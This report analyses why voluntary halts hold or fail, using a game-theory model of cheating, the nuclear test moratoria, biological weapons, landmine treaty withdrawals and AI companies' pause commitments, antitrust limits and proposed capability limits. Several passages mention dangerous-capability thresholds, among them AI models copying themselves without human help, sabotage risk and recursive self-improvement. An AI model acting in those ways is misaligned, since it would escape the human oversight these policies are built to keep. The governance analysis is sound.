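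Irreversible steps may also make a halt harder to start. A mayor or a power company that would accept a pause has more to lose from demolition and will probably fight it sooner. Michigan's officials worked to save Palisades even though nobody had banned it. The Swiss ban, which spared existing plants, probably met less resistance. Neither case tests the idea directly, since no country has offered its voters a choice between reversible and irreversible closure.

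A government can reduce the conflict by choosing the order of dismantling. Removing the fuel and ending normal operation stops most of the danger at once, and the Palisades case suggests that an owner can undo both within a few years at a high but bearable cost. Demolition can wait until a fixed review date, when more evidence is available. The delay costs money, because somebody has to guard and maintain the plant, and it gives opponents of the halt a date to campaign towards. Belgium's plan had no review date, and the country had to negotiate a stop to dismantling in 2026.

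## Rivals who do not stop: weapons moratoria and treaties

A country that stops developing a weapon can fall behind simply because a rival continues. Germany did not face this problem when it closed its nuclear reactors. It gave up electricity, but France's decision to keep its own reactors running did not make Germany weaker. Two rivals may both prefer that neither has a weapon, yet each would gain most if only the other stopped. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, shows when a mutual halt can last.

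### When cheating pays

Suppose two countries agree to stop a weapons programme, and each decides every year whether to keep the agreement. Each gets a payoff of R in a year when both stop, and P when neither does. P is lower than R because both countries spend money and neither gains an advantage. A country that continues in secret while the other stops gets T, which is higher than R. The other country discovers the cheating after k years and then resumes its own programme for good. A discount factor d, between 0 and 1, measures how much a country cares about the future. If d is 0.9, a benefit next year counts for 90% of the same benefit now.

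A country that always keeps the agreement gets

R + dR + d²R + … = R/(1 − d).

A country that cheats gets T for k years and P in every later year, which adds up to

[T(1 − dᵏ) + dᵏP]/(1 − d).

Restraint pays if the first total is at least as large as the second. That means R ≥ T − dᵏ(T − P), or

dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If the victim finds out after one year, d must be at least 0.50. If the victim finds out after three years, d³ must be at least 0.5, so d must be at least about 0.79. A country with a d of 0.7 would keep the agreement in the first case and break it in the second. Rearranging the condition gives the largest temptation at which the halt still holds, T = (R − dᵏP)/(1 − dᵏ).

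**How slow detection weakens a halt (R = 3, P = 1)**

| Years until discovery | Lowest d that sustains the halt if T = 5 | Largest T that the halt survives if d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 21 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 4.1 |

The formula omits S, the payoff to a country that is cheated, because it covers only whether a country would cheat a rival it trusts. But governments that fear being cheated may resume first. S also matters when a rival openly refuses to stop. The other country then gets S if it keeps its own halt and P if it resumes, so in this simple model it abstains only if S is at least as large as P. Companies face a similar choice. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, it pointed to competitors who were carrying on.

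The model also leaves out the time a country needs to restart its own programme, so k should run until the victim can respond, which may be long after it finds out. The model assumes fixed payoffs, but a crisis can raise T within weeks, and a country that cheats can keep its technical lead after others discover the cheating. It assumes no false alarms, but instrument readings from an earthquake can look like those from a nuclear test. It treats each country as a single decision-maker, although generals, scientists and voters often want different things.

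### The informal terms of the 1958 test moratorium

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric nuclear tests between 1953 and 1958, and people around the world came to fear the radioactive fallout. At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. This put Washington under pressure to follow, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a history with declassified documents.

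In the moratorium that followed, each government set its own conditions in a public statement, without a treaty. Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, offered to stop American tests for one year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union tested. He would extend the halt a year at a time, but only if an inspection system was working and wider arms control was making progress. The talks opened in Geneva on 31 October, after all three countries had hurried through a last round of tests.

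The Soviet Union tested again in the first days of the talks. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, Eisenhower (1958) declared that this released the United States from its offer, but he continued the American halt. The Soviet tests then stopped. In August 1959 the Soviet government promised not to resume testing unless the Western powers did, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Atom Tests*. That December, in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) let the American promise run out and promised only to announce any new tests in advance.

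Neither superpower tested for 20 months after the halt's end date, even though the Pentagon constantly pressed for tests. This suggests that neither government wanted to be blamed for testing first.

### Disputes over verification

In 1958 experts from both sides had agreed that a network of 170 control posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons, the force of 5,000 tons of TNT. They did not settle who would staff the posts or decide whether inspectors should visit the site of a suspicious tremor. The United States wanted such visits, and for a time the Soviet Union demanded what amounted to a veto over them. The two sides came close to a partial agreement in spring 1960, but the talks deteriorated after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May.

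In July 1961 a panel of scientists led by the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky advised President Kennedy on whether to resume nuclear testing. According to the State Department's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing*, the panel did not know whether the Soviet Union had tested in secret since 1958, and it could have done so underground without leaving any evidence. If the Soviet Union tested extensively while the United States abstained, it could gain technological superiority in as little as three to four years. But the panel thought no American test was urgent, so Kennedy could wait.

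Panofsky told the National Security Council in August that a country determined to hide its tests could always succeed with enough effort. Kennedy replied that the United States should "clearly resume testing fairly soon", but he worried about the reaction at the United Nations, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Minutes of the 490th Meeting of the National Security Council*. After the meeting he allowed laboratory nuclear explosions equal to one ton of TNT. The previous limit was ten pounds, according to *Memorandum from Bundy to President Kennedy*, a briefing by the president's national security adviser. This 200-fold increase loosened the American testing halt three weeks before the Soviet Union ended its own.

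### The Soviet resumption

On 26 July 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told Kennedy's disarmament adviser, John McCloy, that his scientists wanted tests for a 100-megaton bomb. He said he had told them that the Americans might test first "and thereby help us", according to the Wilson Center's *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961). That month he announced to a meeting at the Kremlin that tests would resume. The weapons designer Andrei Sakharov was the only person there who openly objected, according to the American Institute of Physics history *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. He argued that new tests would teach the scientists little and damage international security.

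The Soviet Union announced on 30 August that it would resume nuclear testing, and it began on 1 September. It carried out more than 40 tests in about two months, mostly in the atmosphere, including the largest man-made explosion ever.

The Soviet Union could not have organised so many tests in a few weeks. The State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961), an American intelligence assessment of 7 September, dated the decision to resume testing to late July but judged that workers had been preparing the test sites for many months. According to the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, an official later estimated that the logistics had begun in the spring and the main build-up in the north in July, and that design work had continued since 1958. These early preparations do not prove that Khrushchev had planned all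 along to break the moratorium. The September assessment called the site preparations "contingent", and a cautious government might have made them in case the United States resumed first.

The assessment gave military and political reasons for the decision. Soviet generals wanted tests for missile defence and lighter warheads, and Khrushchev wanted to show strength in the crisis over West Berlin. He gave the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, a similar political explanation on 6 September, according to the Wilson Center's *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961). He said he had no choice because the West had answered his proposed German peace treaty with threats of war. He also complained that other countries appealed to him to stop testing but not to France, which had begun testing in 1960 and was not bound by the moratorium.

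### The American response

Kennedy (1961) responded to the Soviet tests on 5 September with *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*, and the first American test followed within two weeks. Atmospheric tests took much longer because the United States had dismantled most of its test facilities after 1958. Kennedy did not expect to be ready until late April 1962, almost eight months after the first Soviet test. The Soviet explosions were detected without delay, so the Soviet advantage came from having prepared when the United States had not.

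In a televised address, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962), Kennedy said the Soviet Union had carried out 30 tests of a megaton or more, compared with 20 by the United States before the moratorium. Khrushchev had counted explosions of all sizes when he told Nehru that the Soviet Union had made less than a third as many as the Western powers combined.

Kennedy promised never again to offer a moratorium without inspection. He also rejected another halt with American test teams on standby. He argued that leading scientists would not spend years preparing an experiment that might never take place, and that large laboratories could not stay on alert waiting for another country to break its word. The United States and the Soviet Union exploded more than 200 nuclear weapons in 1961 and 1962.

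### The treaty of 1963

Negotiators still could not agree on inspections. The United States first wanted about 20 a year and would eventually have considered five or six, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than two or three. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. During talks in January 1963, Kennedy postponed some tests but repeated that he would not accept another indefinite moratorium (Kennedy, 1963, *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*).

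That summer the two sides agreed to leave underground tests out of the ban. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed on 5 August 1963, banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Each country could watch for these tests with its own instruments, so no inspectors had to enter Soviet territory. The countries also gave up little of military value. The Panofsky panel had concluded in 1961 that testing only underground would not seriously reduce the range of weapons they could develop, though it would make some tests harder and more expensive.

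The treaty has no end date. A member can leave if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, but it must give three months' notice, according to the text published by Britain's foreign ministry, FCDO (1964). American officials did not rely on getting that notice, because they remembered 1961. They set up a programme that would let them carry out many atmospheric tests within 90 days of a Soviet breach, according to *The possibility of bigger bangs* (2021), an article on nuclear history. Engineers built parachutes and bomb casings into which they could quickly fit a nuclear device. In 1962 Kennedy had called a standby programme impossible, but laboratories that continued testing underground could probably keep their staff and skills.

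The treaty also survived small breaches. Underground explosions sometimes vented radioactive dust, as an American test called Baneberry did in 1970. State Department officials identified Soviet "technical violations", but a "gentlemen's agreement" spared both governments public criticism, according to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013). In the model, a single discovered breach ends the halt permanently. Under that rule, this treaty would have ended within a few years.

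France and China did not join the treaty and went on testing in the atmosphere for years. The superpowers kept to it anyway, probably because neither France nor China was close to matching their arsenals. Burr and Montford call the treaty a public health success, but point out that it made underground tests routine and so helped both superpowers develop new weapons.

### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 without asking for anything in return. His administration had fully reviewed the policy for the first time in more than 15 years, according to the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969). The National Security Archive recounts that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had recommended a study that April, partly because he expected criticism of the programmes.

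In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) said on 25 November that the United States would destroy its biological weapons and limit research to defence, such as vaccines and detectors. The formal order was the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969). Nixon argued that the effects of biological weapons were unpredictable and perhaps impossible to control. He kept chemical weapons to deter other countries from using theirs.

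The superpowers then signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 without a system of inspection. By then the Soviet Union had secretly begun to expand its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

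The model accounts for the Soviet side fairly well. With the payoffs in the example, a government that expects to hide its cheating for 15 years prefers restraint only if d is at least 0.95. But in the model the victim also resumes once it discovers the cheating, and the United States did not.

The likely reason is that S was no lower than P. The United States could threaten nuclear retaliation, and its own biological weapons would not have protected its soldiers from Soviet ones, whereas vaccines might. Biological weapons are also cheap compared with nuclear ones, so a rich nuclear power had good reason not to show poorer countries how useful they could be. But the American halt did little to restrain the Soviet Union. Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet programme before emigrating in 1992, later recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement. Neither country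 could easily check whether the other had stopped.

### Five countries leave the landmine treaty

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, also called the Ottawa Convention, prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them. It took effect in 1999 and had 165 members by early 2025. Russia never joined and has used mines extensively in Ukraine.

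In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines. They wanted to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice" in defending NATO's eastern border, according to JURIST's *Poland, Baltic states recommend withdrawing from Ottawa Convention over security concerns* (2025). Finland soon made the same decision. All five countries border Russia and cited its invasion of Ukraine. Their decision also came after the United States suggested it might attach conditions to its promise to defend its allies, according to the Arms Control Association's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*.

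Withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty takes effect six months after the United Nations receives notice. The Baltic states gave notice on 27 June 2025 and left on 27 December, followed by Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. According to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026), no humanitarian disarmament treaty had lost so many members. Brussels Signal (2025) reported that Lithuania planned to start producing mines in early 2026 in cooperation with Finland.

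In its notice, published by the United Nations (2025), Estonia said it would still support efforts to relieve the suffering mines cause. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) said the withdrawals unnecessarily put civilians at risk, and 101 Nobel laureates signed an appeal in defence of the treaty. The demining charity MAG acknowledged that Russia's neighbours had legitimate fears, but objected to the indiscriminate harm mines do and asked the five countries to keep observing the treaty's standards.

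Mines can remain dangerous for decades, and most of the people they kill or injure are civilians. The two sides disagree mainly about whether mines would slow an invasion enough to justify that harm. A government that expects an invasion may accept that risk on its own territory, especially if it records where its troops lay the mines. But the ministers asked only for the freedom to use mines, so the military benefit is still hypothetical, while a stockpile makes their use more likely.

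The notice period did not lead any of the five to reconsider. It may have encouraged them to leave early, because a country that is at war when the six months end must remain in the treaty until the war is over. Governments that think they may need mines therefore have to leave while they are at peace. Ukraine was already at war in 2025, so it could not do this and announced that it was suspending the treaty instead.

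### Where the model fits

| | Test moratorium, 1958–1961 | Test ban treaty, 1963 | US biological weapons halt, 1969 | Landmine treaty, the five that left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military value of what stopped | High | Low, since underground tests could continue | Low for a nuclear power | Low in peacetime, higher if Russia invades |
| Verification | No agreed system | Each country's own instruments | No means of checking the Soviet programme | Members report on themselves; Russia is outside |
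| Legal form | Separate public statements | Treaty | Presidential order, then a treaty from 1975 | Treaty |
| Notice before leaving | A US promise to announce tests first | Three months | None at first, three months under the treaty | Six months, longer in wartime |
| Change in threat | Berlin crisis | Tension eased after the Cuban missile crisis | Soviet programme exposed | Russian invasion of Ukraine |
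| Result | Ended after 34 months | Held | Held | Five reversals |

The 1963 treaty fits the model best. Both superpowers had agreed to stop, each could quickly detect a breach by the other, and neither had much to gain from cheating. Both were ready to respond, which kept k short, and better relations probably led them to value the long-term benefits more.

The earlier moratorium fits the model less well. Slow detection made it fragile, as the model implies, and worried Kennedy's advisers throughout. But Khrushchev ended it publicly, not through secret tests, when his test sites were ready and the Berlin crisis had made a display of force more useful to him. Monitoring that detected only explosions would have given no warning. Inspectors would also have had to watch the preparations, which were harder to define and which a country could defend as a precaution.

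The landmine withdrawals fall outside the model because the halt was never mutual. Everyone knew that Russia had mines, so neither faster detection nor more patience would have changed anything. The five governments changed their view of S, the payoff from going without mines while Russia used them. While they considered an invasion unlikely, they gave up little by going without mines, and membership brought some diplomatic credit. After 2022 they decided that S had fallen below P, the payoff when both sides use mines. The United States made the same comparison when it learned about the Soviet biological weapons, and reached the opposite conclusion.

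Legal form mattered less than military value in these four cases. Until 1975 any American president could have restarted the biological weapons programme with a new order, and none did. The landmine treaty was legally binding from the start, but each of the five countries could leave with only its own political approval and six months' notice.

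## Promises by AI companies to pause

An AI company that has promised to pause can withdraw the promise on the day it publishes a new policy, whereas a country leaving the landmine treaty must give six months' notice. The best-documented pause commitment comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop if a stated danger sign appeared. It dropped the promise in February 2026, without having announced a pause under it.

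### How a pause commitment works

A complete pause commitment must specify a dangerous capability, a test for it, the safeguards a model with that capability needs, a duty to stop if those safeguards are not ready, and who can change these terms. Anthropic (2023) covered all five in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September.

The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. The model showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to add much to what people could find with a search engine. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths, or if it passed half of a set of tests of whether it could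 copy itself and keep running without human help.

Anthropic promised to test its models every three months and whenever their effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power a developer would have needed to train an equally good model with older methods. The company wanted the tests to give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model that falls just short of the warning level at one test can grow at most fourfold before the next. It would then be at no more than two-thirds of the dangerous level, so the company would still have time to stop.

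This margin was reliable only if the company had correctly estimated where the danger began. A year later, Anthropic acknowledged that in one area it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin, and that its methods could not predict such margins with confidence. It dropped the figure from the next version.

If a test gave a warning and the security measures for the next level were ready, Anthropic would apply them and continue training. If they were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the danger was real, it would keep training paused until the measures were in place. If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock away its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and senior executives would consider deleting them.

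Anthropic also prepared for pushback against a pause by promising to manage its finances so that it could afford one, and to let customers keep using the models they already had. But its board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body.

### The exception for reckless rivals

Anthropic's 2023 policy required the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build them outpaced its ability to meet the corresponding safety rules. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement by Anthropic to the British government, called this perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and said the company was adopting the rules unilaterally.

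Anthropic allowed one narrow exception. In an "extreme emergency", it might loosen the rules substantially after consulting governments. Its example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, at a time when AI could help to prevent it. In a footnote, the company added that even if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

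Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) accepted much of the reasoning that the earlier footnote had rejected. Under the policy, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. The rationale was that Anthropic would be adding little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge how high that risk was and press the US government to act.

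Other changes made a pause less likely. From 2024, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve interim safeguards that gave the same protection but were quicker to introduce. In March 2025 the company dropped its promise to define the tests for each new level before training models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated level 3 safeguards, it narrowed the range of dishonest employees whom level 3 security had to stop, arguing that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from elsewhere. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still began by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

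| Version | Duty to pause | Effect of what rivals do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever safeguards fall behind capabilities | Rules may loosen in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0, October 2024 | If a model in training needs level 3 security that is not ready | Rules may loosen if any frontier developer passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | None that applies regardless of rivals | Anthropic must delay if it has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards that it has not matched |
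| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.0, though Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases | As in 3.0 |

### Why Anthropic dropped the commitment

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 on 24 February, it said the danger thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they posed little risk, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models appeared before such studies finished. Anthropic had activated level 3 safeguards as a precaution, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case for asking others to do the same.

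The company had hoped that governments would step in as the thresholds approached, but it said they had moved slowly and prioritized competitiveness and growth. It also doubted that one company could build the strongest safeguards alone, citing the research institute RAND, which had judged protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

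Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) added the argument that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Ambiguous thresholds are a real defect, since a company cannot reliably keep a promise without knowing when it applies. The missing safeguards are a weaker reason, because Anthropic had promised to stop in exactly that situation. The safeguards might take years to build, which explains why the promise had become so hard to keep. The argument about rivals depends on how likely they are to continue, and on whether a pause by a leading company would persuade governments to restrain them, which nobody has tested.

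### The incentive to stay below the line

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, describes a further justification for the change. Declaring that a threshold had been crossed would have meant very costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it, which could mislead the public about the risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a threshold had been crossed, mostly on the basis of the company's own tests.

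Anthropic's handling of one threshold shows how much room for judgement these promises left. Its old policy set a threshold at the point where a model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the danger of models pursuing harmful goals. On 10 February 2026 the company determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so there is little sign that it was hiding a danger, but it removed the threshold just as it was becoming unable to show that its models were still below it.

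The higher threshold has been hard to define too. It originally meant AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Because progress multiplies, in Anthropic's example a normal year makes training nine times more effective, while a year at double the rate makes it 81 times more effective (9 × 9). Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July version, a company whose AI does most of its research might still be below the threshold, as long as overall progress is not speeding up.

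### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep at least its level 3 protections, which include controls on access to the models and software that blocks dangerous requests. It recommends but does not promise more demanding measures, such as security against state-backed thieves.

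Anthropic must also publish Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. The roadmaps set public goals that the company will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. The reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally. If Anthropic finds that the industry is imposing a high risk, it can still go ahead on the grounds that its own models add little to that risk. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve the report, which has to explain the comparison with rivals and what the company did to seek regulation.

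Anthropic still makes two conditional promises to delay "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automated research. The first applies if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and lasts only while Anthropic keeps a significant lead. The second applies if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk of catastrophe, and lasts until Anthropic's own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one company has weak or unknown safeguards, probably the most likely case. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

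Anthropic has since strengthened outside scrutiny a little and narrowed internal scrutiny. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report. Otherwise, the policy requires one only if the report covers a highly capable model and omits information that an outside researcher would need. The version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July lets the company limit the full text of a report to about 200 employees. Before then, all staff with ordinary clearance were entitled to it.

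### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Critics say Anthropic employees had told them the commitment was binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, head of the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, as saying that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus was tied to resist the Sirens. Some also told Habryka they were ready to pause if they could not secure their systems against state-backed hackers.

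Mowshowitz also reproduces an older exchange with Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic. Someone had complained that the policy was unclear about when the company would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and pointed to the sentence in bold. After version 3.0 came out, he said he had been arguing that the conditions were clear and had not meant that they would never change.

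Anthropic's policy always allowed amendments and contained an exception for rivals from the start, but this is a weak defence because a promise to pause is useful only if it holds when pausing is inconvenient. Anthropic had also advertised the promise to a government as the policy's most notable feature. People who relied on the promise when deciding whether to work for the company or support it had reason to think it was more than a statement of current intention.

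Yet not all the critics think Anthropic should have kept the promise. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought abandoning it was right, but wanted the company held accountable for breaking its promise. Mowshowitz preferred an open admission to a quiet breach later. He pointed out that under the 2024 footnote Anthropic could lower its safeguards once a rival had crossed a threshold or was about to, while under the new policy it can cross first.

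Williams and Freund at first took a rather negative view of Anthropic dropping its promise to pause, but became more positive. They believe that without the commitment Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that a report admitting high risk will attract much less attention than a pause would have. But they had already doubted that the company would stop. They compared three options: pausing and falling behind, keeping the promise but using the exception, or dropping the promise and explaining why. They preferred the last, partly because using the exception would tempt Anthropic to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it was not.

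That comparison leaves out the option of keeping the promise until the feared situation arrived. Staff would have kept planning for safeguards that the company considered out of reach, but the commitment would have stayed in force while Anthropic did not yet need to break it.

Eleven other companies have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and the two authors also worry that some may imitate Anthropic by weakening theirs, but without adding anything like the Risk Reports. California, New York and the European Union now require companies to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, partly following Anthropic's example, but companies still have considerable freedom over what to promise in them.

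### Rival clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and both later made some of their safeguards depend on what competitors do.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, treats some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do society little good unless every relevant company adopts them. Whether Google DeepMind adopts them may depend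 on whether others do.

OpenAI's clause is more demanding than Google DeepMind's. It applies only after a specific release, and it requires the company to make its decision public. Google DeepMind can withhold a safeguard simply because the rest of the field has not adopted it.

Both clauses have the same weakness as Anthropic's 2024 footnote. Once one dangerous system is on the market, a second may add little to the risk, and a third even less. Each company can then lower its standards by arguing that its own contribution is small, and the least careful developer ends up setting the standard for the others. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective slows this process, but OpenAI does not specify how much more protective it must be.

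### Anthropic's offer to pause together

If fear of rivals is the main reason companies don't pause, they could agree to pause together. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause their largest training runs for six months, but none did (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow or temporarily stop frontier AI development if other developers at or near the frontier also did, and if each could verify that the others had stopped. It was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their successors with little human help, and thought the world should have the option to slow or pause. Anthropic's model was already writing more than 80% of the code that the company added to its codebase, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic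 urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would only change which company was in front. A useful pause would need several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who settles disputes. Nobody has yet worked out these terms. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* compared such a pause to extremely complex arms control.

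An agreement to pause can last only if cheating is detected quickly, but verification would be hard, as it was for nuclear tests. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* noted that frontier AI relies on massive computing infrastructure, which complicates monitoring. Large data centres are easy to find, but an observer outside cannot tell whether the computers are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

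Anthropic planned to discuss coordination with policymakers, researchers and other AI companies over the following months. The Next Web objected that a company proposing a joint pause keeps building until the others agree, and noted that none had agreed.

### Why a joint pause might be illegal

Even if rivals could verify a pause, American law might forbid them to agree on it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually judge agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits for competition against the harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn some agreements, such as those to limit output, without considering the justification. A joint pause is on its face an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

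Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, explains that the legal danger depends on how the pause is designed. He starts from a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under that scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who stop developing similar models. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

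| Design | Legal danger | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, since the companies have agreed on nothing | Weak, since rivals may continue |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers pauses | Intermediate, since one company's failed test still stops the others | Stronger, if the auditor is independent |
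| The companies sign a formal agreement to pause | High, since a court may treat it as an automatic violation | Strongest, if they can verify it |

The features that make a pause effective also increase the legal risk, because commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties for leaving would all help a court establish that competitors had made an agreement.

A safety argument might not protect the companies even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient with AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who have no dealings with the companies. But a company's lawyers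 must also consider years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits by state attorneys general, whom the federal government cannot restrain.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are already reviewing their guidance on cooperation between competitors, and could say when they would apply the rule of reason to a safety pause. A statute requiring developers to stop at certain thresholds would largely remove the antitrust problem, because developers would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. Felstead considered such a statute the cleanest solution but thought it unlikely to pass soon. He did not want a general exemption for AI companies, which could use safety as cover for ordinary collusion.

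### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

OpenAI proposed its own form of coordination in November 2026, two months after it paused the training of its most capable models. On 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested industry-wide limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, published an essay calling for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities.

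Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human capabilities improved. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), Altman and Brockman wrote that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it far exceeded human understanding. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

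To calculate perplexity, researchers have a model predict a text it has not seen, one word fragment at a time. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th fragment that really came next, the loss over N fragments is

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ,

and the perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely options. OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, or a perplexity of 2.7. Its models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). A small difference in the number can thus correspond to a very large difference in ability, so the exact position of a limit would matter a great deal.

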